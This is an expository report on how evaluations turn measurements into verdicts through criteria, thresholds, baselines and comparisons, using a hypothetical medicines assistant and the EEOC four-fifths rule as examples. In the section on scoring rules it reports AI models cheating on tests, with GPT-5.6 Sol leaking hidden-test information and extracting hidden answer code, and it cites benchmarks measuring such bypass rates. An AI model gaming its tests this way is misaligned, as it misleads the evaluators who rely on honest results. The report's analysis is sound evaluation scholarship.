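# Normative Criteria and Thresholds in Evaluations

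## What turns a measurement into a judgement of quality

An evaluation tries to find out how good something is, such as a medicine, a school programme, a job candidate, a piece of software or an AI system. Evaluators usually measure first. A measurement uses a stated procedure to assign a value to some attribute, such as the number of errors per thousand answers or the milligrams of a substance per litre of water. That value alone doesn't show whether the result is good. The evaluator also needs a normative criterion, which is a rule about which values are better or which are acceptable. ("Normative" means concerned with how things ought to be.) If the rule names a value at which the verdict or the required action changes, that value is a threshold, or cutoff. Examples include the pass mark in an exam and the legal limit for lead in drinking water.

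In a hypothetical case, a company has built an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Testers ask it 1,000 questions. Pharmacists check the answers against a reference work and find 30 wrong, an error rate of 3 per cent.

Many people will feel at once that 3 per cent is terrible, since a wrong answer about a dose can kill somebody. Others, who remember how badly earlier systems did, will be impressed. Both groups accept the same count. They disagree because each has added something to it, and writing the inference out shows what kind of thing that is:

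1. The assistant gave 30 wrong answers to 1,000 questions about medicines.
2. An assistant for questions about medicines is acceptable only if at most 1 per cent of its answers are wrong.
3. Therefore this assistant is not acceptable.

Line 1 is the measurement, line 2 the normative criterion and line 3 the verdict. Without line 2, the verdict does not follow from line 1, whatever the number. A different criterion can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the company considers the assistant acceptable if it makes fewer mistakes than pharmacists who answer the same questions from memory, and those pharmacists get 5 per cent wrong. The same 30 errors would then support the opposite verdict.

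The pharmacists' 5 per cent is a second measurement, and adding it does not by itself produce a judgement of quality. It bears on the verdict only because the company's rule makes pharmacists the baseline, the reference case for comparison. Someone could accept both figures and still reject that rule, perhaps because the people who will use the assistant would otherwise read the printed leaflet, which is hardly ever wrong. A weaker rule, that fewer wrong answers are better, only ranks assistants. It puts this assistant ahead of one with 40 errors but does not settle whether anyone should use either.

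### Scriven's logic of evaluation

The best-known account of this inference comes from Michael Scriven, a philosopher who argued for decades that evaluation is a discipline with its own logic. In *The Nature of Evaluation Part I*, Scriven (1999) defined evaluation as the systematic determination of merit, worth or significance. He argued that an evaluative conclusion needs value premises and usually also factual premises about a thing's nature, performance or impact. A complicated evaluation can have several hundred premises, which the evaluator must combine in what he called the synthesis step. He thought this step was very different from the simple deduction and statistical inference more common in science. The medicines example does not show how difficult the step can be, because it has only one criterion and one measurement.

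Evaluators usually set out the logic in four steps, which Ozeki, Coryn and Schröter (2019) list in *Evaluation logic in practice*: establish criteria, set standards, measure performance and compare it with the standards, and synthesise the results into a judgement of value. For the assistant, an evaluator might begin with two criteria, accuracy and clarity. She then sets a standard for each, say at most 1 per cent of answers wrong, and at least 90 per cent of test readers able to repeat the instructions correctly. She runs the tests and gets 3 per cent and 95 per cent, so the assistant has failed on accuracy and passed on clarity. The first three steps don't determine how to combine these results into an overall judgement. For that she needs a further value premise, such as a rule that an assistant that fails on accuracy fails overall.

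In Scriven's usage, criteria are the dimensions on which an evaluator judges a thing, such as accuracy, and standards are the levels required on those dimensions. One example of a standard in his *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation* is the rule that an A on a certain test requires a mark of 85 per cent. In this report, "normative criterion" means the whole rule, including both dimension and level, as in "at most 1 per cent of answers may be wrong". The term also covers rules that give a direction but no level.

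Scriven treats "good" as a word that refers to a different set of properties for each kind of thing. A good apple has no worms or bruises, though their absence is not part of the definition of an apple. A good clinic has certain equipment, but most people who know what a clinic is could not name that equipment, and the right equipment changes as medicine changes. Many evaluations therefore have to start by identifying the criteria for a good thing of the kind being evaluated, then tie each criterion to something an investigator can observe. Evaluators of a medicines assistant have to write the list of criteria themselves, because people don't learn what makes a good one from everyday life.

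The value premises need support too, and Scriven lists eight places where evaluators usually find it: legal principles, scientific and mathematical standards of truth, professional or cultural or organisational standards of conduct, needs assessments, definitions, market research, logic, and ethics. A law might impose the 1 per cent rule, for example, or a professional body might hold human pharmacists to a similar standard. A needs assessment might count against the rule if it showed that many patients have no other source of advice and would be better off with an assistant that errs 3 per cent of the time than with none. Such considerations often conflict, and Scriven thinks a logic of evaluation is most needed when they do. He traces its methods for balancing them to jurisprudence and moral reasoning.

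Ozeki and colleagues surveyed two independent random samples of American Evaluation Association members and found that 71.84 per cent (plus or minus 5.98 points) were unfamiliar with the scheme. Many followed its steps anyway. About 82 per cent identified criteria, 61 per cent set performance standards, 62 per cent compared performance with standards, and 75 per cent combined the findings into an evaluative conclusion. People can evidently reason this way without training in the theory.

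Those percentages are a little worrying, though, because more members reach a conclusion than set a standard. The gap remains, but only just, at the edges of the reported margins (at most 68 per cent set standards and at least 69 per cent reach conclusions). Some evaluators seem to deliver verdicts without having said what level would have been good enough. The exact size of the gap deserves little weight, because the figures are self-reported and "setting standards" may mean different things to different respondents.

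### The same inference in software and in AI

Software engineers use a similar structure under other names. Their international measurement standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Measurement process* (2017), defines decision criteria as "thresholds, targets, or patterns used to determine the need for action or further investigation". The definition also covers values that describe how much confidence a result deserves. The standard's introduction says that measurement does not initiate change by itself and should lead to action, not just accumulate data.

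An early version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Software engineering — Software measurement process* (2002), gives the example of a manager who wants to judge the quality of a software design while the team is still producing it. Inspectors read each package of design documents, and an analyst divides the number of defects they find by the number of lines of text to get the package's defect density. The analyst then uses the densities of all the packages to compute a central value and control limits, which ordinary variation should rarely cross. Any package whose density falls outside the limits requires further investigation.

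This verdict depends on a rule as well as on data. The calculation gives only the two limits, and people wrote the instruction to investigate whatever lies beyond them. The limits also mark what is unusual, which is different from what is bad. If every package from a careless team were riddled with defects, they would all fall within the limits, and one with remarkably few defects might fall outside. This decision criterion can therefore trigger an action without any judgement of quality, and a manager who wants such a judgement has to add a rule about what defect density is acceptable. ISO/IEC allows for that as well, since decision criteria may come from plans, historical data or rules of thumb, and a planned defect rate at least records what somebody wanted.

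*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), by a group at Google DeepMind, describes how evaluators run a specific test, as opposed to probing a system to see what turns up. They select a target, such as a risk of harm, operationalise it by turning it into something observable, and measure that. Then they judge the result against a "normative baseline" to decide whether the system is good, fair or safe enough. This baseline is a criterion, not a reference case like the pharmacists. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), which has several of the same contributors, describes evaluation as assessing a system's capabilities, robustness and impacts against goals or risks, and as requiring someone to decide at what point performance is good or safe enough.

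In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, the same generative model might go into an application that gives people access to news or into a tool for creative collaboration. Developers can run the same test for false statements on both, but they may apply different thresholds, because people who read news are more likely to take the output as true, and a falsehood there does more damage. The same test result can therefore lead to different verdicts. The practical advice that follows is to run general evaluations early and publish the results, so that whoever builds a product can decide whether the model suits it. For the medicines assistant, this would mean publishing the 30 errors in 1,000 as well as the verdict. A firm that makes quizzes for pharmacology students could use the error count, but someone else's verdict on whether the model is suitable for patients wouldn't help it.

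### Do all the values come from the criterion?

In *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, Scriven argues that some facts carry value in their context, so the criterion does not supply all the normative content of an evaluation. For example, that someone has just broken the world record for the hundred metres is both a fact and a form of praise. Following the philosopher John Searle, he also argues that the fact that Jones promised to repay a debt to Smith implies that Jones should repay it. If that is right, a verdict can follow directly from an observation.

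Each of these judgements still depends on a criterion, even if nobody states it. The step from promise to duty uses the premise that promises create obligations, which Scriven takes to be true by definition. Praise for the sprinter relies on the rule that a faster time is a better one. Nobody states these rules because nobody doubts them, and "30 wrong answers about medicines" sounds damning for the same reason. The unstated rule becomes noticeable when somebody contests the praise. Scriven imagines a critic who accepts the sprinter's time but disputes what it is worth, because the track was exceptionally favourable and the new time beat the old one, set on an ancient track, by a hundredth of a second.

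Robert Stake, another leading evaluation theorist, disagrees more deeply. In *The evolving syntheses of program value*, Stake, Migotsky and colleagues (1997) reject Scriven's claim that the basic logic of evaluation consists of criteria and standards. They argue that valuing is already part of perceiving, and that this valuing, repeatedly refined, is more basic than any rule. Part of this is obviously right. A pharmacist who reads an answer that doubles a child's dose sees it as dangerous straight away, without first reading it as neutral words and then looking up whether it is bad.

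Scriven can accept most of that as psychology. In *Evaluation*, Scriven (2001) grants that a trained eye can often see merit in gems, skill in diving and illness in patients directly, and that some evaluation consists only of skilled observation. His logic concerns what supports a verdict, which the evaluator may put into words only afterwards. If a colleague thinks the answer harmless, the pharmacist will point to the child's weight and the maximum recommended dose. She has then stated a criterion, and it supports her verdict as well as if she had written it down beforehand.

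Part of Stake's objection still stands. Suppose the pharmacist also reads the 970 answers marked as right and notices a dozen that are accurate but so alarming that a patient might stop taking a medicine he needs. She saw this fault before anyone had a criterion for it, and an evaluation that only checked results against the list would have missed it. Stake and colleagues object to criteria that an evaluator treats as complete before looking. Their alternative, which suits a case like this, is to use goals, issues, decisions and even elements of Scriven's own rules as temporary grounds for reconsidering what one has seen, and to subject the emerging interpretation to harsher criticism.

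They also doubt that explicit rules reduce bias, since bias will enter through the statements of need, the standards and the weights. A company eager to launch could indeed write 5 per cent into line 2 and then follow the logic without error. But an outsider can read and challenge a written 5 per cent much more easily than an overall impression, so explicit criteria make bias easier to find, even though they don't make an evaluation impartial. Weidinger and colleagues make a related point when they call identifying and documenting normative choices a first step towards accountability.

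Values also enter through the measurement itself. Line 1 of the argument, the supposedly factual one, contains the word "wrong". To count 30 wrong answers, the pharmacists had to judge 1,000 answers by comparing each with a reference work under some marking rule. A stricter rule, such as one that marks an answer wrong for leaving out a rare interaction with another drug, might have raised the count to 45. The testers then gave every error the same weight, so a wrong storage temperature counts for as much as a tenfold overdose. Scriven makes this complaint about exams. He argues that scoring rests on a judgement of quality in the allocation of every point, and that when each question in a multiple-choice test earns one point, that judgement is false for almost every test.

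Weidinger and colleagues stress that choosing what to evaluate already requires a judgement about which harms matter, and so does choosing a metric. In their example, an evaluator who measures social bias through the association of gender with occupations has taken a view of where harm is likely to occur. Similarly, if the 1,000 questions about medicines were all in English, the 3 per cent error rate does not cover patients who ask in Spanish. Nor does it show how many people would act on a wrong answer, since that depends on who uses the assistant and what warnings they see. A tester who counts wrong answers rather than misled patients has chosen what matters, or at least what is practical to measure.

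These choices may be self-serving. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, model an evaluation with three parties: the subject, the evaluator and society. They distinguish three sets that people tend to conflate: the cases with the property society wants, the cases with the property the evaluator wants, and the cases that pass the test. These sets can differ. For example, a university that inflates its grades may get better teaching evaluations, larger donations and happier students, while the grades become a worse measure of what anyone has learned. The paper's cases are about students, job applicants and athletes, but the distinction also applies to the assistant. The public wants an assistant that does not harm patients, while the company may want one that it can sell by spring. An assistant passes if it makes few mistakes on the company's own 1,000 questions, so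 the company could report a low error rate by choosing easy questions, without falsifying any marks.

So the strong claim fails, because values enter through the choice of target and questions, the marking and the weights, and because an attentive reader of the answers may see merits and faults that no listed criterion covers. The narrower claim that survives is that even a correct count can't produce a verdict by itself, though a wrong count can undermine one. Whatever values went into producing the figure of 30, it supports neither release nor refusal until someone adds a rule about how many errors are too many, and the verdict gets its force from that rule.

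A criterion needs support from a law, a need, a professional standard, an ethical reason or another source like those on Scriven's list. The rule "An assistant is acceptable if the number of its errors is even" has the form of a criterion, and it logically implies that an assistant with 30 errors is acceptable. It persuades nobody, because it has no such support. A judgement based on a criterion has only as much authority as the criterion gets from its sources.

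Disputes about the measurement and disputes about the criterion need different remedies. Someone who says that the marking was too lenient, or that the questions were too easy, is asking for a better measurement, and the pharmacists can redo the work. Someone who says that 1 per cent is too strict for people with no other source of advice may accept every mark the pharmacists gave. More testing will not change that person's mind, or the mind of someone who thinks 1 per cent is far too lax.

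## Deciding what counts as success and which direction is better

Evaluators have to decide what a success is before they can count successes. A stricter marking rule might have raised the medicines assistant's error count from 30 to 45. For AI systems that work on long tasks, this choice can make a result many times larger or smaller.

### Three scores from one test

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports many of its findings as a 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that a system completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that the time horizon is not how long the system keeps running.

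In the summary of its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) reported that it had caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. By cheating, METR means that a model improves its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task Sol packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then had to decide what to do with such runs, and it published the result under three rules:

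| Treatment of runs in which Sol cheated | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust.

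Counting cheating as failure fits the purpose of the measure, because a customer who orders a program that would take a person twelve hours to write has no use for code that only passes the tests. But the rule may make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

Discarding the runs avoids that problem but assumes that the remaining runs are representative. If Sol cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes failures and inflates the score. Discarding them also left METR without data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is very wide.

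Counting cheating as success seems hardest to defend when an evaluation measures how long a task a model can complete, since the hidden answer to a twenty-hour task may be no harder to extract than the answer to a one-hour task. It makes more sense for someone who wants to know what a model can get done by any means.

METR already had its standard rule when it tested Sol, so it can't have picked the rule to suit the result. It also published the other two figures, so readers who prefer a different rule can see how much the result depends on that choice. METR did conclude that Sol would not allow full automation of AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

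The human side of the measure also needs a scoring rule. METR bases the length of a task on the average time of the people who completed it and ignores those who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. This makes sense because a task that most people give up on is probably harder than the times of the few who finished suggest.

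Sometimes a scoring rule is wrong. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, it changed or removed some because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring program had errors. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* mentions cases in which agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) worked towards a score stated in their instructions but lost marks because the scoring rule didn't match those instructions.

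For open-ended work, there may be no program that can check for success, so people have to judge it. METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes several such tasks, one of which had models design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). "Useful to METR's researchers" is probably closer to what matters than anything a program could check, but another team might apply that criterion differently.

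### What a direction allows

Once the scoring rule is fixed, the simplest normative criterion to add is a directional one, such as "a longer time horizon is better" or "less cheating is better". It lets an evaluator rank systems and track progress from year to year, which is often all they need.

Evaluations can track progress reliably even when the level of the scores is in doubt. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task would affect it, for example if METR recruited stronger people for the harder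 tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

Knowing whether higher or lower scores are better does not show that a system is good enough. CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a rate of 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of all, then 39 per cent for Muse Spark 1.3 and 75 to 78 per cent for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. But a firm that wants an agent to prepare its accounts may find cheating in one job out of nine intolerable and decide to use none of these models. Among models that rarely cheat, even the one ranked last might be acceptable.

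The ranking also depends on the test. Gray Swan, a start-up, ran a different test of much the same behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a rate of 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5, behind four OpenAI models, the best of which had 0.8 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a higher rate than Grok 4.7 (62.8 per cent against 50.9), whereas on CheatBench Grok's rate was slightly higher, though the versions may differ. A rule that allowed cheating in at most 5 per cent of runs would have passed Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test and failed it on CheatBench.

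Knowing which direction is better is not enough to judge how much better one result is than another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, gives the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. The score has roughly halved, but users' exposure to harm may not have, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm outside the test.

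### When two scores can't be ranked

A difference also has to be larger than chance would easily produce. By the rule that fewer errors are better, the medicines assistant with 30 errors came out ahead of one with 40. That was too quick. Suppose each assistant answered its own random sample of 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far chance typically moves it, is then

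√(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97 + 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 8 errors.

Two equally accurate assistants would differ by 10 errors or more in over a fifth of such comparisons, so these counts are weak evidence about which is better.

The same counts can be much stronger evidence if both assistants answered the same questions. Suppose the second assistant missed the same 30 questions as the first, plus 10 more. The two then differ on only those 10 questions, and the first is right on all of them. Two equally good assistants that differed on 10 questions would split them 10 to 0, in either direction, about once in 500 times. An evaluator who reports only the totals leaves this information out.

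Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes Sol's 11.3-hour horizon as roughly on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Claude Mythos. For an early version of Mythos, Metavert gives a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Each model's estimate lies well inside the other's interval, so the figures do not show that Mythos is ahead. METR's tasks also measure horizons of this length poorly, since only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours. A task-by-task comparison might still distinguish the two models.

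Yu and colleagues find that scores on many safety benchmarks often shift with the random seed, the wording of the prompt or the version of the evaluator, and that unless developers document this variation, it is hard to tell an improvement from noise. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, recommend significance tests and confidence intervals for this reason. They also think that knowing when and why a model fails is often much more important than knowing its rank.

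### Correctness, goodness and features

So far "better" has meant more of something or less of it. *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) divides the criteria for human evaluation of computer-written text into correctness, goodness and features. The Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form for recording the details of such experiments, uses the same distinction. Belz and Thomson (2024) present its third version in *HEDS 3.0*.

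A correctness criterion has a best value, and evaluators can state the conditions under which any output reaches it. For example, a text is perfectly grammatical if it contains no grammatical errors. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), a system in which language models grade text, uses a correctness score of this kind. An answer receives the maximum score if it is fully correct, and a lower score depending on the number and severity of its faults.

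With a goodness criterion, evaluators can say which of two outputs is better but have no general way to tell when an output is as good as possible. Belz and colleagues use fluency as their example, because a text with no clumsy phrases might still be more fluent. The natural metric is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which readers prefer one system's text to another's. *MAUVE* (2021), a paper on measuring how far machine text is from human text, classifies its human judgements as goodness criteria. Its readers saw two texts and either chose one, "definitely" or "slightly", or called a tie. A win rate depends on the opponent, so a system that scores 60 per cent against one opponent could score 90 per cent against a weaker one.

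Features are properties of which more may be better or worse, depending on the context. Belz and colleagues mention that being funny may be desirable in a program that writes stories but is inappropriate in one that writes nursing reports. The AI metric Distinct seems to measure a feature, namely how varied a system's wording is. A companion chatbot that always uses the same phrases is tedious, but a medicines assistant should probably word a dose the same way every time.

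Even when a criterion has a best possible value, such as zero errors, evaluators still have to decide how many errors are acceptable. Knowing the best value makes that threshold easier to debate, because people can say how far a result falls short of perfect. A goodness criterion has no best value, which is one reason evaluators so often compare systems with each other or with human writers.

The classification is only useful if researchers say which criterion they are applying, and often they don't. In their survey of 468 human evaluations of generated text, Belz and colleagues found that over half of the reports did not define the criterion and about a fifth did not name it. Papers that use the same name may also mean different things by it. For example, some define readability as ease of reading and others as fluency.

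Automatic metrics have a similar problem. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on language generation and concluded that researchers use general metrics as broad stand-ins for quality, without specifying which aspect they mean. Unless they specify it, the rule "higher is better" is hard to dispute.

Belz and Thomson would like researchers to complete the datasheet before they run the experiment. It records the type of quality, its definition and the exact question that evaluators see, so a researcher who completed it beforehand could not decide after seeing the results that a shorter or more cautious answer was better.

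The boundaries between the three kinds are not fixed. In a footnote, Belz and colleagues accept a reviewer's point that fluency can become a feature, since an expressionist poem may be better for being less fluent. I expect most correctness and goodness criteria to have such exceptions. These criteria differ from features because the same direction is better for nearly all the uses people care about.

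### Attributes whose direction depends on use

Many safety benchmarks report a refusal rate, the share of requests that a system declines. When all the requests are harmful, a higher rate is better. One such benchmark, AIR 2024, gives 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 1 for a refusal. Yu and colleagues note that its main metric counts only the responses that score 1. In ordinary use, most requests are harmless, and refusing a harmless request is a fault.

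In a hypothetical test, the company with the medicines assistant tries two versions on 200 harmful requests, such as how to poison somebody without detection, and 800 harmless ones, such as how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (of 200) | 20 (10 per cent) | 4 (2 per cent) |
| Harmless requests refused (of 800) | 16 (2 per cent) | 120 (15 per cent) |
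| Overall refusal rate | 19.6 per cent | 31.6 per cent |

Neither a higher nor a lower overall refusal rate is better in itself, because an assistant that refused everything would turn away the frightened parent, and one that refused nothing would help the poisoner. The first two rows each have a clear direction, since fewer harmful answers and fewer refusals of harmless requests are both better. Splitting a feature that has no clear direction into parts that do is often the best approach. The split shows what the company has to weigh, but it doesn't settle which version is better overall, since B does better on the first row and A on the second.

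The company should also consider how common each type of request is. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests version A answers 10 harmful ones and refuses 1,998 harmless ones, while version B answers 2 and refuses 14,985. Moving from A to B therefore prevents 8 harmful answers but refuses nearly 13,000 more harmless requests. That may be worth it if the harmful answers would help poisoners, but it looks foolish if the same information is on every leaflet. If a larger share of requests were harmful, the move would prevent more harmful answers for each additional harmless request refused. Yu and colleagues show that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once the calculation includes how often the problem arises in practice.

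Whether a higher score on a cyber evaluation means a better system depends on who will use the system and for what. Each exercise has a clear success condition, so scoring a single task looks like checking for a correct answer. But suppose a model breaks into 60 of 100 practice networks, where its predecessor broke into 40. A security firm that wants to find the holes in its clients' systems before criminals do will see the increase as a reason to buy the model, while a safety team that wants to know how much the model could help those criminals will see it as a warning.

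Yu and colleagues use a similar contrast to explain how safety benchmarks differ from performance benchmarks. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than the much older GPT-2, but a safety assessor may judge it worse because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. The ability that makes it a good chemistry tutor also makes it more dangerous. Yu and colleagues call the performance comparison descriptive and the safety judgement normative. "Descriptive" is slightly inaccurate, though, because calling GPT-5 better for its coherence relies on an unstated criterion, as praise for the record-breaking sprinter did.

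Which direction counts as better also affects which scoring rule is cautious. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which is strict for a customer comparing products. But METR was also asking whether Sol could be dangerous, and for that purpose a longer horizon is more worrying, so the same rule gives the most reassuring of the three figures. A cautious safety tester has some reason to look at the higher figures, although they are unreliable, and to treat Sol's skill at finding hidden answers as a capability in its own right.

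Even for visible misbehaviour, less is not always better. METR found Sol's cheating undesirable, but took some comfort from how openly it occurred, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR might become more worried if future models visibly cheated much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Finding fewer incidents in one model than in another is a good sign only if the testers would have caught about the same share of incidents in both.

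## Using a cutoff, a range or a comparison, and combining several criteria

Knowing which direction is better is enough to rank systems. Deciding whether to release an assistant, hire an applicant or accept a software delivery also requires a threshold, and thresholds come in several forms.

### Fixed cutoffs, ranges and levels

The simplest criterion is a fixed cutoff, such as "at most 1 per cent of answers may be wrong". Developers know in advance what they have to achieve, outsiders can check whether they achieved it, and the verdict doesn't depend on which other systems were tested.

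A single limit rarely suits every case. *From Complexity Measurement to Holistic Quality Evaluation for Automotive Software Development* (Heidrich, Kläs and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in the car industry, where manufacturers commonly give software suppliers a list of fixed limits. One usual measure is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. Older approaches required it to stay below 10 in every system, because tangled code is hard to maintain. But tools now generate more and more of the code in cars from models. Developers edit the models rather than the code, so a high count may do no harm. MISRA, whose coding guidelines the industry uses, sets no such limits in its C++ guidelines and leaves them to each industry, organisation or project.

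A range has two limits and suits attributes that can be too low or too high. Pharmacies keep most vaccines between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius because both heat and freezing can spoil them. The medicines assistant might need a range for how often it tells people to see a doctor, since it will miss emergencies if it hardly ever does so and is useless if it always does. An evaluator who considers only one of these failures will set only one limit.

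Graded levels make sense when several responses are possible, but an extra level is worth having only if somebody does something different when a system reaches it. The company might release the assistant to everyone if it gets at most 1 per cent of answers wrong, only to pharmacists if it gets up to 3 per cent wrong, and to nobody above that. AI developers use levels like these in their safety frameworks, with stricter precautions at each step.

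An early-warning level is set short of the value that matters, to give people time to act. Suppose a company must withdraw its assistant if the error rate passes 1 per cent. It tests once a month, needs two months to fix a fault, and assumes that the rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a month. In the worst case, the rate crosses the warning level just after a test, so the company takes a month to notice and two more to fix the fault. The rate can rise by 0.3 percentage points in those three months, so the warning level should be 0.7 per cent. If the rate could change faster, the company would need a lower level or more frequent tests. This margin covers change over time, and any guard band for measurement error must be added to it.

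### Judging by comparison

A threshold can also depend on how something else performs, such as human pharmacists, the previous version or the other applicants.

In *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright discussed judging excellence by competition, as when a runner beats the others, and by achievement, as when she covers the distance within a set time. In the same year, the psychologist Robert Glaser drew a similar distinction for educational tests. A norm-referenced test compares a pupil with other pupils, so a result might be "better than 70 per cent of the class". A criterion-referenced test compares the pupil with a standard of performance, such as being able to solve quadratic equations. Glaser complained that norm-referenced scores show which pupil is more proficient without showing what either can do.

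Whether a test is norm-referenced or criterion-referenced affects which questions belong in it. A question that every pupil answers correctly is useless for ranking them, so the makers of a norm-referenced test have reason to drop it, even if it covers the most important thing in the course. The same question should stay in a criterion-referenced test.

Absolute and comparative judgements both presuppose a purpose. Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci explain in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022) that, on von Wright's account, an instrument may serve one purpose excellently and another badly. In their example, scissors are good for opening a parcel, although using one's hands would be better. Both judgements can thus be true, and someone who only wants the parcel open may not care about the comparison.

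Comparison is unavoidable when places are scarce. An employer with three posts and thirty good applicants can't hire everyone who meets the standard. Comparison also helps when nobody knows what absolute number to ask for. Heidrich and colleagues describe a newer approach in which engineers set the limit relative to the values in an existing or similar system, for example by requiring that complexity not rise, or that it fall by 10 per cent. Such a target is realistic, but it carries over any faults of the old system.

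A relative criterion can be met even when everything it compares gets worse. Suppose the assistant gets 3 per cent of answers wrong and pharmacists working from memory get 5 per cent wrong. Some years later, the pharmacists have come to rely on such assistants and get 9 per cent wrong from memory, while the assistant gets 7 per cent wrong. The assistant still meets the criterion by the same two percentage points, although both now give patients worse advice.

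A moving baseline can cause similar harm gradually. If the company allows each version a tenth more errors than the last, starting from 1 per cent, the error rate may reach about 2.6 per cent after ten updates (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), even though every version passed. The company can prevent this by comparing each version with the original or by adding an absolute limit. In AI safety, the choice of baseline determines what counts as marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what already exists.

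### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule in US employment law is one of the best-known comparative thresholds. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a federal agency that enforces the ban on discrimination at work, states the rule in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, enforcement agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages people of some race, sex or ethnic group.

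Suppose an employer hires 60 per cent of the applicants from one group and 45 per cent from another. The ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the rule indicates adverse impact. A second employer hires 4 per cent and 3 per cent, which gives the same ratio and the same result. But with 1,000 applicants in each group, the first employer hires 150 fewer people from the disadvantaged group and the second hires 10 fewer. The gap of 150 is almost seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The gap of 10 is between 40 hires and 30, the same counts as the two assistants' errors, which were weak evidence of any difference.

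The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. The first employer rejects 40 and 55 per cent of the two groups, a ratio of 1.38, while the second rejects 96 and 97 per cent, a ratio of 1.01. Judged by rejections, only the first has a noticeable disparity. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines gives the example of an employer that turns away anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10 per cent of Hispanic people and 4 per cent of non-Hispanic whites. The selection rates are 90 and 96 per cent, a ratio of 0.94, well above the cutoff. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be turned away. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact, because the difference is statistically reliable and large enough to matter.

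The agencies can depart from 0.8 because they never meant it as a legal definition. The EEOC calls it a rule of thumb that keeps the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies. If the ratio is below 0.8, the agencies want more information, and an employer who keeps using the procedure should have evidence that it is valid, for example that test scores predict job performance. A ratio above 0.8 does not permit an employer to discriminate by up to 20 per cent.

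The agencies also disregard low ratios that rest on very few people. In one example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, which gives rates of 20 and 15 per cent and a ratio of 0.75. If one more Black applicant had been hired instead of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies also don't rely mainly on significance tests, because when there are few hires these tests often fail to confirm even a large real difference.

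The rule may soon stop being official policy. In 2025, after an executive order from President Trump, the EEOC told its staff to close most charges that alleged only disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy harms one group more than others. Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* notes that individuals can still sue. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC submitted a final rule for White House review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines, probably including this rule. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEOC's agenda projected that the change would take effect in January 2027, and the guidelines generally apply until it does. Withdrawing them would not abolish liability for disparate impact, which comes from the Civil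 Rights Act of 1964.

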